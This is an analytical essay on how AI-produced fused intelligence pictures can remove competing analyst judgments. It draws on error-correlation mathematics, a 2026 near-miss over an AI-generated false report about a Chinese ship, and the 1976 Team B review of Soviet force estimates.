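# Loss of competing intelligence analysis when AI produces one fused picture

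## What intelligence fusion is and why separate analysts matter

Intelligence fusion combines reports from several sources or sensors into one account of a situation. Armed forces and intelligence services have long done this with clerks, map tables and committees. AI systems now do a growing part of the work, including sorting incoming reports, recognizing objects in images, drafting summaries and updating shared maps. The resulting account, called the fused picture, can reach thousands of people at once. It is meant to give them all the same starting point, but it also gives them the same mistakes, which may go unnoticed if everyone reads the same AI-made picture.

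Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN story (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), described a report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran and placed components of a nuclear weapons program aboard a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The Jerusalem Post's summary of the story, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, says armed personnel were planning to board and military aircraft were in the air. Before the operation began, an analyst at special operations command found that AI had generated the report and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to an analyst.

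The Jerusalem Post's wording leaves open whether a second reader or the original chatbot user found the problem. If a second reader found it, a check worked, though late. If the original user did, nobody else who received the report had stopped it by the time aircraft were flying. A chatbot answering one analyst also operates on a much smaller scale than a fusion system that feeds a whole command.

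### From raw reports to a judgment

In *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating observation and interpretation to a service that can go where they cannot. A minister cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so case officers collect intelligence by recruiting someone who does. Collection also includes photographing missile sites by satellite and intercepting plotters' calls.

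Most raw intelligence is of little use until specialists process it by translating calls, decrypting messages and labeling what photographs show. An all-source analyst then studies human sources, intercepts, imagery and public material and writes down what they mean together. An estimate goes further and addresses questions that photographs can't settle, such as whether a government intends to build a bomb.

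The steps do not always run in that order. According to *The Processing & Exploitation Phase of the Intelligence Cycle*, from the newsletter pangearesearch, 2022 US joint doctrine allows some material to go straight to users without full all-source analysis. Those users may have one reading of the evidence and no competing channel, meaning no other analyst, agency, sensor or model that has reached its own judgment on the same question.

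The National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the US agencies' joint written judgment on a question, is at the formal end of the scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) describes the process. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts under the Director of National Intelligence, circulates terms of reference that set the main issues and drafting duties. One or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies coordinate it, and the agency heads and the Director then formally consider it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* reports that as many as seventeen agencies have taken part. It adds that agency representatives meet to argue over the text and the CIA's clandestine service vets the sources, two steps that matter for catching errors. A fast estimate takes two to three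 weeks, but the 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear program took seventeen months.

The National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) dates from 1950, and from the start its findings were the director's. The agency chiefs could not outvote him, but they did not have to concur, and a chief who disagreed could put an alternative view in a footnote. The law requires an estimate to include alternate views, though only "whenever the Council considers appropriate". After the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, parts of which were badly wrong, officials tried harder to show where agencies differed and why. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* describes an estimate that put the differing assessments in the body of the document, where a hurried reader is more likely to see them.

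*Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote* (Carlin, 2005) describes how agencies dissent from intelligence estimates. Robert Carlin ran the Northeast Asia division of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), the State Department's small analytic agency. He explains that an agency that cannot accept the majority view "takes" a footnote, usually after a long argument, and others may quietly join it. Analysts rarely agree on anything, he says, so footnotes ought to be common. They are scarce because superiors lose their nerve, and because an agency with doubts can stay quiet and hope that INR will object. Carlin writes as a veteran of the bureau that dissented most, and with some relish, but if his account is even roughly right, an estimate without footnotes is weak evidence that everyone agreed.

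The number of agencies can also overstate the number of independent opinions. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, which found that the drafters of an NIE are usually the same analysts whose earlier work it compiles. Separate analysts can also converge out of caution. Two former officials and a current one told Reuters in November 2026 that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views because they fear retaliation (published in The Jerusalem Post as *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*). A later version of the story, *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026), reports that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025 and has resumed with some of them in recent months.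 A CIA spokesperson said that the agency "participates fully". AI fusion should therefore be compared with a human system that already works unevenly.

### What a fusion system does, step by step

In one invented case, a satellite photographs a long covered truck at a rail yard. In an intercepted call, a man says "the delivery" has come. An informant reports that a missile has arrived in the town.

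The software first takes in these reports along with thousands of others and ranks them, since no one can read everything. CSIS, a Washington think tank, proposed in *The Analytic Edge* that such tools learn each analyst's preferences and extend that learning across teams and agencies. Two analysts who sort their own incoming reports will read different things, and one will sometimes bring up a report that the other skipped. The ranking can replace their disagreement over what deserves attention. If one model puts the informant's report at the bottom of both queues, neither analyst will read it and bring it to the other's attention.

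The next step is matching, which means deciding whether the photograph, the call and the informant's report concern the same truck. For moving objects, matching produces a track, a computer's running record of one detected object, with a number, position, course and identity. People who keep separate logs argue about matches. One of them may think, for example, that the man on the phone was waiting for cement. Once the software has joined the three reports, later users see one truck with three pieces of supporting evidence. They may also be double counting, or treating two reports as independent when both come from the same original source. This would happen if the informant had heard about the missile from the man on the phone.

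Classification is the step of deciding whether the truck is a missile launcher or a cement truck. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery for the US government, describes in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* its work to make its models match or exceed human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. For aircraft, part of the evidence comes from IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio exchange by which a friendly aircraft identifies itself. A missing reply is ambiguous, because the aircraft could be an enemy or a friend whose equipment has failed. At this step, software can replace the disagreement between two specialists who look at the same object and identify it differently. A model that is right more often than either specialist is a real improvement, but relying on it can still remove objections that one of them would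 have raised.

When reports conflict, an analyst or a program has to weigh them. Suppose one informant says a truck carried a launcher and another says it was empty. Analysts who have handled both informants will differ over which to trust, and a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) can include their disagreement. Fusion software commonly scores the possible answers and passes on the likelier one. A user who sees "launcher, 80 percent" cannot tell whether all the evidence pointed weakly to a launcher or whether most of it pointed strongly that way but one good source contradicted it.

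The AI system now summarizes the intelligence, either in a paragraph or as a symbol on a map. CSIS describes the map as a common operating picture, a near real-time display that combines sensors, collection streams and public material in one interface. Negotiators at a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) meeting can spend hours on whether a sentence should read "probably". The argument is tiresome, but it is the last point at which someone with a doubt can get it into the text. A symbol on a map has no footnote to record that doubt unless someone designs one.

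Distribution comes last. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that the agency had begun to label some products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and that "no human hands" took part in sending them out, as Breaking Defense reported. The label is candid and useful, but automatic release removes an officer's chance to refuse to release a report. The audience is also large. NGA's version of Maven, an AI system for analyzing imagery, had 20,000 active users by May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025).

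A monoculture forms when many users rely on the same source, method or model. Monocultures are prone to common-mode failure, in which one fault makes several parts that seem separate fail together. In the invented case, a brigade, an air wing and an embassy may each confirm to the others that the truck is a launcher, when all three are reading the same classifier's output.

None of the six steps has to suppress disagreement. CSIS also recommends using AI to surface reports an analyst has undervalued and to suggest alternative hypotheses, and software can keep doing this when a colleague would tire. Whether a given system does so depends on what its designers asked for and what its users have time to read.

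### What a second analyst can add

Analysts can be independent of one another in at least three ways, and each kind of independence fails differently. People who defend separate analysts often treat these kinds as one.

A second analyst may have different evidence, such as another informant, another radar, or a photograph from another angle. This protects against a bad source. If an informant lied, ten analysts working from the same file can all be misled, however differently they think.

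A second analyst may instead use a different method on the same evidence. One person measures the truck's shadow, and another checks which unit normally uses that rail yard. This protects against a bad inference. If an analyst wrongly assumes that long covered trucks carry missiles, more photographs of such trucks will only reinforce the mistake.

Institutional interest is less respectable than either. An air force may gain funding when the count of enemy bombers rises, and a foreign ministry may have a negotiation to protect. The Congressional Research Service notes that agency perspectives can shape an estimate's conclusions, for instance when a judgment about a threat has large implications for US forces. Such stakes distort analysis, but they also give agencies a reason to search hard for flaws in a rival's argument. An AI model has no budget to defend, so relying on one removes a source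 of bias but also a motive for checking.

A channel can have separate evidence, a separate method or a separate interest without having the other two. Ford's *Estimative Intelligence* describes a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) as bringing together all the evidence the agencies hold and sharing it among them. An agency that dissents from an NIE is therefore likely to be applying a different method or interest to the same evidence. Two radars that feed one identification program collect separate evidence but share a method. Two language models from rival companies that read the same summaries share evidence, and how much their methods differ needs to be measured.

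### For and against one picture

The case for merging intelligence starts from disasters. Congress wrote the National Security Act of 1947, which created the CIA, with Pearl Harbor in mind. Various parts of the government had held warning signs of the attack, but nobody had put them together. Former officials made the same complaint after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The failure is usually blamed on stovepipes, channels that pass information up their own chain without sharing it sideways. CSIS describes the analyst of 2020 as working across several message queues, closed-off shared drives and manually kept spreadsheets, with no interface to join them. Separate pictures can also contradict one another when two units have to act together. Beth Sanner, a former deputy director of national intelligence, told Reuters in 2026 that policymakers needed a more integrated view of the world but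 were getting a less integrated one.

Some in and around the CIA would go much further. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, propose that AI turn the traditional cycle into a continuous exchange in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time. The obvious benefit is speed, but a critic would object that this removes the pauses between stages, when a second person reads the draft.

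The opposing worry is that a single picture removes the people who would have found its faults. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) raises a similar worry about analysts who write with AI. A stovepipe hides evidence, but it also keeps one office's mistake from spreading to the next. When everyone shares a wrong picture, it looks the same to them as a right one. An error that no one in a competing channel disputes is a silent error, because its users have no cue to look again.

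The two sides are partly talking about different problems. Analysts miss connections when agencies don't share evidence, but they lose a check on their conclusions when nobody judges that evidence separately. Agencies can share evidence and still judge it separately, as the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) does on paper, but this takes time. A committee with seventeen months can consider several opinions about Iran, while an air defense crew with a few minutes needs one identity for each track. AI fusion is therefore most attractive for fast decisions, where the case for separate judgment is weakest.

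The loss from replacing several judges with one also depends on how good each judge is and how often they would have been wrong together. Error correlation measures this overlap in mistakes. It is 0 when two judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always err on the same questions. The effective number of judges captures the same idea by counting how many fully independent judges would be worth as much as the group. Seventeen agencies that share their evidence and many of their assumptions may be worth only a few independent ones.

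## How shared errors reduce the value of a second judge

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how much more accurate a group of independent judges is than a single judge on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem*, lists the four assumptions of his jury theorem: the group decides by simple majority, each juror is right more than half the time, all jurors are equally good, and each votes independently. Under these assumptions, a majority vote of three jurors, or any larger odd number, is more likely to be right than one juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is instead wrong more than half the time, the majority approaches certain error as the jury grows (Shapley and Grofman 1984, *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the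 presence of interdependencies*).

Suppose three analysts each decide whether a truck carries a missile, and each is right 80 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4 percent. The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time. With five such analysts the majority is right 94.2 percent of the time, and with eleven, 98.8 percent. The majority does better than any single analyst because their mistakes fall on different trucks, so two colleagues can usually outvote the one who is wrong.

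Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy, and keeping the analysts apart does not guarantee it. A secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another, but common causes still push their votes the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several, including shared evidence, a shared method, and noise or heat in the room. Because of these common causes, one juror's mistake makes it more likely that the others have been misled too.

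### One false source

Now suppose that 10 percent of the questions rest on a false source that all three analysts believe, so all three get those questions wrong. If each analyst is still right 80 percent of the time overall, each must be right on 88.9 percent of the remaining questions. The majority is wrong on 3.4 percent of those remaining questions, or 3.1 percent of all questions. Together with the 10 percent that all three get wrong, this makes the majority wrong about 13 percent of the time.

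| Judges, each right 80% of the time | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, one shared false source | All wrong, independent errors | All wrong, one shared false source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% | under 0.001% | 10.0% |

Adding more analysts never brings the majority's error rate below 10 percent. In a group of three, the shared source raises that rate by about a quarter, but it makes unanimous errors, which no analyst disputes, more than twelve times as common. A supervisor who tracked only how often the group was right would see a modest decline and could easily miss the cause.

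Dietrich and List (2002) proved the general result in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. In Condorcet's model each juror receives a separate signal about the truth, whereas in theirs all jurors see the same body of evidence and differ only in how they read it. For example, if the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene, every juror sees that hair, and so would a thousand more. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Extra jurors bring the verdict closer to the best possible reading of the evidence, but only new evidence can correct for evidence that is misleading.

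Even that ceiling assumes that jurors tend to read evidence well. Dietrich and List require each juror to agree with an ideal reader more than half the time, whatever the evidence. Analysts who all learned the same wrong rule of thumb about covered trucks would fail to meet this requirement when judging them, and a larger group of these analysts would be more reliably wrong.

### How many judges a group is worth

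In the 1990s, Krishna Ladha studied how much votes can be correlated before Condorcet's theorem fails. According to Kaniovski's summary of Ladha's 1992 paper, the theorem holds if the average correlation is below a limit, which falls as the jury grows. In 1993, Ladha assumed that votes are independent given the jurors' common information, and still found that a majority beats any single juror. In 1995, he studied opinions that spread by contagion. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, reports that in one such model the group remains more reliable than an individual but never approaches certainty.

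These results are fairly reassuring about large electorates, where most pairs of voters have little to do with each other, but less so about a fused picture. If everyone reads the same picture, each new reader's judgment is as correlated with the others' as the previous reader's was, so adding readers does not lower the average correlation.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, put a number on the loss for judges who estimate a quantity, such as how many missiles a country has. Suppose each of n analysts has the same error variance v, meaning the average squared size of the error, and none is biased. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has variance v/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because the part of the error that the analysts share does not cancel.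 Setting this equal to v/m, the variance for m independent analysts, and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When the correlation between judges' errors (r) is 0.2, three judges are worth 2.1 independent ones. When r is 0.8, they are worth 1.15. As more judges are added, the group's worth approaches 1/r independent judges, so no group can be worth more than five at r = 0.2 or more than 1.25 at r = 0.8. Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds "remarkably low". Seventeen agencies with an error correlation of 0.2 would be worth about four independent ones.

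Correlations among human experts can be high. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, with a mean correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. These correlations between forecasts overstate the overlap in errors, since two excellent forecasters would agree simply because both were right. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured the correlation between errors directly and found a mean of 0.77 among three companies' AI models, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent models.

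In Broomell and Budescu's model, the strongest influence on whether experts agree is how much their pieces of information overlap. Two analysts who look at different indicators will still converge if the indicators move together. In the extreme case, the same information is counted twice, a familiar problem in sensor networks. Random carelessness lowers the correlation between experts' judgments, so a low correlation is not good in itself. Broomell and Budescu also describe Robin Hogarth's 1978 result that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can help more than adding the most accurate expert available. An intelligence service that hires only on individual track records could therefore build a weaker group than one that also considers whether candidates make different mistakes.

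The effective number is only a rough guide for majority votes, because the correlation between pairs of judges does not determine how a larger group behaves. In the false-source example, the errors of any two analysts correlate at 0.44. Kaniovski derives a formula for majority accuracy in a group with no dependence beyond pairwise correlations. With the same 80 percent accuracy and 0.44 correlation, the formula gives three analysts a majority error of 23 percent, which is worse than the 20 percent error of one analyst working alone. This group is less accurate than the false-source group, even though all three analysts are wrong together on only 5 percent of questions, against 10 percent with the false source, because its errors more often fall on exactly two analysts, who then outvote the third.

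### How often the second judge objects

A decision-maker with two judges often wants to know how likely the second is to point out an error by the first, which is a simpler question than how accurate the majority is.

If two judges each err at rate q on yes-or-no questions, and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong with probability q² + rq(1 − q). The first term is the probability that both err by coincidence, and the second is what the correlation adds. Dividing by q gives the chance that the second judge is wrong when the first is, q + r(1 − q). Otherwise the second judge is right and therefore disagrees, so the chance of dissent when the first judge is wrong is 1 − q − r(1 − q) = (1 − q)(1 − r).

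When each judge is wrong 20 percent of the time (q = 0.2) and their errors are unrelated, the second judge objects to 80 percent of the first one's mistakes. This falls to 44 percent in the false-source example and 16 percent when the errors correlate at r = 0.8. If two judges with unrelated errors agree, the chance that they are wrong drops from 20 percent to about 6 percent. At r = 0.8 it drops only to 18 percent, so the second judge's agreement gives an official almost no reason for more confidence.

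Lower correlation also produces more false alarms. When the first judge is right, the second wrongly disagrees with probability q(1 − r), or 20 percent of the time for independent judges at q = 0.2. Because the two judges are equally accurate, the second is right in half of their disagreements, so a disagreement is a reason to look again but does not show which judge to believe.

How to measure r, the correlation between judges' errors, is open to argument. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed test results in which language models had seemed to err on the same questions far more often than chance would explain. After they accounted for differences in question difficulty, much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. The estimates also depended on which models were in the sample.

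To predict how often no one will dissent, the dissent formula should use the unadjusted correlation rather than their adjusted figure. In the false-source example, the analysts err independently once we account for which questions the false source affected, so adjusting for difficulty could remove the whole correlation even though all three would still be wrong together. The adjusted figure helps in deciding whether to replace a judge, since a new judge of similar quality will not help much with questions that everyone gets wrong.

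### The case for one better judge

Suppose an AI system fuses all the available reports and is right 95 percent of the time. Over 1,000 questions it makes 50 mistakes, while the majority of three independent analysts makes 104. It would take seven such analysts to do better than the system. If the analysts all rely on the false source, no number of them could do better. A fused system that relied on the same source would also fail on those questions, so to be right 95 percent of the time it must have better evidence or be able to tell that the source is bad. Fusion is supposed to be good at finding contradictions across thousands of reports.

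Majority voting works poorly when some judges are better than others. Shapley and Grofman consider five independent judges, two who are right 90 percent of the time and three who are right 60 percent of the time. Their majority is right 87.7 percent of the time, less often than either of the two best judges alone. Accuracy rises to 92.7 percent if the two best judges decide whenever they agree and the majority of the other three decides when they don't. In general, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)). Sometimes these weights let one judge decide every case. If three judges are right 55, 60 and 70 percent of the time, for example, the third should decide alone. A central system that knows each source's record can apply such weights consistently, but a committee of agencies will find this hard because each takes pride in its own judgment.

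The drawback is that nobody contradicts the system, so all 50 of its errors are silent errors. The three analysts are unanimously wrong on only 8 questions in 1,000. In their other 96 errors, one analyst has the right answer but is outvoted. The value of that dissent depends on how officials respond to it. The analysts also split on 384 questions where the majority is right, so the dissenter is mistaken in four out of five of their 480 disputes. An official who sees this record may reasonably start to ignore dissents.

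A reviewer who settles every dispute by siding with the majority is right 80 percent of the time and gains nothing. The reviewer would have to settle more than 91 percent of disputes correctly to bring total errors below the fused system's 50. Even a perfect reviewer would have to conduct 480 reviews to end up with 42 fewer errors than the system. Those reviews would be worthwhile only if the burden of each one, including the delay, were less than about one-eleventh of the harm from an error.

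For most routine work, a panel of competing analysts is not worth the delay. If a system misjudges a ship's position, the next satellite pass will probably correct it. But if it wrongly concludes that a foreign government has decided to build a bomb, the mistake may go undetected for years and could lead to war, so a few weeks of argument are worthwhile. Dissent can be useful in such cases even if nobody resolves it, because a minister who knows the judgment is disputed can choose a step that is easier to reverse.

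A service may not have to choose between the system and its analysts. Shapley and Grofman's weights give the 95 percent accurate system more weight than any two of the 80 percent accurate analysts, but less than all three. If officials follow the system except when all three analysts object, accuracy rises to 96.8 percent. The analysts would object unanimously on only about 33 of every 1,000 questions and would be right on about 26 of those, so officials would face far fewer mistaken objections. This works only if the analysts' errors are independent of the system's and of one another's, which is probably not the case when analysts look at the fused picture before making up their minds.

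### Losses without a false source

So far the damage has come from judges who answer the same question and fail together. Intelligence work also involves choosing from a list, such as deciding which report to read first or which site to photograph. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove a theorem about hiring which shows that sharing a good algorithm can do harm in this kind of choice even when nothing unusual has gone wrong.

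Two firms are each hiring one person from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's runner-up. If the second firm uses its own evaluator instead, it gets that evaluator's first choice unless the first firm has already hired that person.

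The theorem needs two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list must be better on average than the second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because such a rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by using, whatever the other does. But if both use it, their two hires together are worse than if both had kept their human evaluators. The two researchers compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey.

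The loss can be small. In one example with three candidates, the firms' combined result is about 4 percent worse than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that such losses may be hard to notice because no sudden failure draws attention to them.

They also say that sharing an algorithm does not always hurt. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the human evaluators, both firms should use it. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Under another, with fifteen candidates, the second firm can do better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

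Two intelligence teams that choose leads from one AI-ranked queue are in a similar position to the firms. The second team takes the next lead in the queue, even though a separate reading of the reports might have ranked a neglected lead first. Unlike the firms, which hire once, the teams can return to a lead they passed over, provided it has not gone cold.

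## Team B and the 1976 estimate of Soviet forces

A second group of analysts is useful because the evidence might lead them either to agree with the first group or to disagree. In 1976 George Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, let three panels of experts, together called Team B, write their own assessments of Soviet nuclear forces. They used the same secret files that the agencies' analysts, called Team A, were using for that year's National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). On one of the three questions, the government picked experts who were almost certain to disagree with Team A.

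### The request for a competing analysis

The agencies issued this estimate, numbered NIE 11-3/8, every year, and officials had complained about the series for a decade. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* traces the complaints to the mid-1960s, when the Soviet arsenal grew faster than the agencies had expected. The Office of National Estimates, which drafted the text, pushed for consensus and put the disagreements it could not resolve in footnotes. William Colby, who became director in 1973, abolished the office and assigned the drafting to individual officers, partly to make room for dissent. In 1966 a White House aide had dismissed officials' suggestion of outside reviewers as "another Gaither panel", a reference to a 1957 exercise that greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear capabilities.

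On August 8, 1975, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, complained to President Gerald Ford about the 1974 estimate. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), the physicist John Foster said the estimate gave readers "an unwarranted complacency" on the basis of very few facts. He said analysts felt pressed to fill gaps with judgments, which gradually came to be treated as facts as they were repeated from year to year. He wanted two teams to compete on the most important questions. Ford answered that ten years earlier "we put all of them together" to get a single viewpoint. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger agreed that the agencies blurred their disputes, but he warned that a standing request for two views would become "stylized", presumably because agencies ordered to disagree would do so whether or not they had grounds.

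Colby resisted in a letter to Ford, which Carver (1975) circulated to the agency heads in *DCI Comments on NSC Staff and PFIAB Proposals*. Colby wrote that he could not see how an ad hoc group would produce a more thorough assessment than agencies that already had all the information and consulted outside experts. He argued that such a group could sketch alarming things the Soviets might build, but that intelligence officers also had to judge how likely each one was. The agency heads unanimously endorsed the letter. Colby suggested that the board read the 1975 estimate, which was about to appear, before anyone changed the process.

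The board met the managers of that estimate in December 1975, and the discussion soon stalled over missile accuracy. Analysts express accuracy as the radius around the target within which half the warheads fall. Accuracy mattered because the United States kept its Minuteman missiles in hardened silos, which only a close hit would destroy. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* recounts an argument over physicist Albert Latter's method for working out the accuracy of an older Soviet missile. Foster said nobody had disputed the method. Howard Stoertz, who managed the estimate, replied that Foster must mean nobody had "refuted" it, since the agencies' analysts had examined and rejected it. He added that the analysts had almost no chance of refuting it with data from distant sensors.

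Edward Teller, another physicist on the board, thought it improper to set aside a technical judgment with such large consequences. He said the difference in accuracy had the same effect as making the warheads eight times as powerful. By the usual rule of thumb, a warhead's effectiveness against a silo rises with the two-thirds power of its yield and falls with the square of its miss distance, so halving the miss distance has about the same effect as multiplying the yield by eight. Everyone in the room was arguing from the same data. Foster wanted the agencies to report the worst and best cases the data would support, while George Carver, Colby's deputy for the estimates, said they could not give a policymaker only the two extremes.

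Bush replaced Colby in early 1976. Pulcini attributes Ford's change of mind to the challenge from hard-liners in his own party that election year. The agencies had also lost some standing. According to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet defense spending in May but left its estimate of Soviet weapons unchanged. Bush wrote "let her fly!! OK" on a note asking permission to propose rules for the experiment.

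### Three panels with the same files

The board's new chairman, Cherne, set out the rules in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*. Three panels would work apart from Team A, see everything Team A saw, and finish their drafts at the same time. The two sides would then exchange drafts and meet to defend their use of the evidence, without trying to compromise. Each side could revise its draft and would comment in writing on the other's. The director would issue the estimate as usual and send the panels' papers to selected readers in a separate volume.

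Much of this was sensible. Because the two sides drafted separately, neither could edit the other's conclusions, and the ban on compromise preserved disagreements that the old drafting office would have smoothed over. Equal access to the evidence kept either side from winning by hinting at secrets the other had not seen, but it also meant that a misleading sensor reading would mislead both.

The rules for choosing members were weaker, requiring expertise, security clearance and no part in drafting the estimate, but not a range of opinion. Bush was to consult the board's evaluation committee, whose members included Foster and Teller, so people who had complained about the estimate helped choose its reviewers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) confirms that board members took an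 active part in the selection.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet strategic objectives. Pulcini lists among its members Paul Nitze, a veteran official; Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency; and Paul Wolfowitz, and describes them as well-known critics of détente and of the arms talks with Moscow. The panel's task also favored finding a greater threat. In the excerpts reprinted as NIPP's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, the panel wrote that it was to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the agencies thought. A clever group can make a good case for many false claims, and no panel was asked whether a good case could be made that the Soviets were less threatening.

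In its report of December 1976, the objectives panel accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. Because Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, the panel said, the agencies assumed that Soviet leaders did too. It also argued that the agencies relied on "hard" data from satellites and other sensors and neglected "soft" evidence such as Soviet military doctrine. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, that they wanted superiority in every branch of the military, and that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

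The accuracy panel argued that Soviet missiles would land closer to their targets than the agencies believed. The air defense panel studied whether Soviet defenses could stop low-flying American bombers. Foster had raised this with Ford in 1975, pointing to a sharp rise in Soviet exercises against low-level attack. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called the debates with these two panels the most rewarding, with real give-and-take, but its published account leaves out what the air defense panel found.

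Team B changed the estimates, though less abruptly than the press reported. The Senate committee rejected a *New York Times* claim that the panels had turned the 1976 estimate "around 180 degrees". Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found that the agencies at first contested the accuracy panel's conclusions but generally assumed more accurate missiles in their estimates after 1976. In the next year's estimate, they described the Soviet goal as being able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". It is hard to say how much of this Team B caused. Cherne had found the tone of the 1975 estimate noticeably more anxious than that of the one before, the Air Force had already recorded a minority position in it, and the objectives panel itself acknowledged that the agencies had become more realistic over the previous two years.

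### What Soviet records showed

Podvig checked the claims against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry.

| Typical miss distance | Agencies before Team B | Agencies after Team B | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multiple-warhead missiles (from 1974) | 470 m | 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions (tested from 1977) | 280 m, expected in the early 1980s | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

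The agencies had already overrated the missiles' accuracy, and they overrated it further after Team B. By the rule of thumb above, assuming a miss distance of 470 meters made each warhead look about twice as effective against a silo as it really was, and assuming 400 meters made it look nearly three times as effective. Podvig does not blame Team B for the whole error. He argues that the change from 470 to 400 meters made little difference by itself, but that when the Soviets began testing improved missiles in 1977, the agencies apparently mistook them for the far more accurate generation they had not expected until the 1980s.

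Together, the mistakes produced what Americans called the "window of vulnerability". In 1981 the agencies estimated that a well-executed Soviet strike could destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman silos. Podvig calculated that the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991. The agencies also thought Soviet silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, but the strongest were built for 1,500 and about two-fifths for 150 or less.

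Judgments about Soviet intentions are harder to check. A 1995 study based on interviews with former Soviet officials concluded that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of an American first strike. One general recalled that Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button in a 1972 exercise, according to the History News Network's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Retired generals have reasons to remember their side as defensive, and Podvig agrees that such testimony needs documents behind it. His documents describe heavy spending on hardened silos, mobile missiles and a command system that could work after an attack. All of these would serve retaliation, but would also help a country that meant to fight a long nuclear war. The better evidence against a planned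 first strike is that the Soviets developed a guided warhead but did not deploy it in those years, even though it would have greatly improved the accuracy they needed to destroy American silos.

### Critics and defenders

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of outside review and thought the board had found real weaknesses. It called the 1976 estimate's discussion of Soviet objectives too brief to be useful. But it objected that the members of the objectives panel represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", and concluded that this had "predetermined" the outcome. The panel also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the board and the director had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Then someone leaked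 a garbled account of the dispute to the press.

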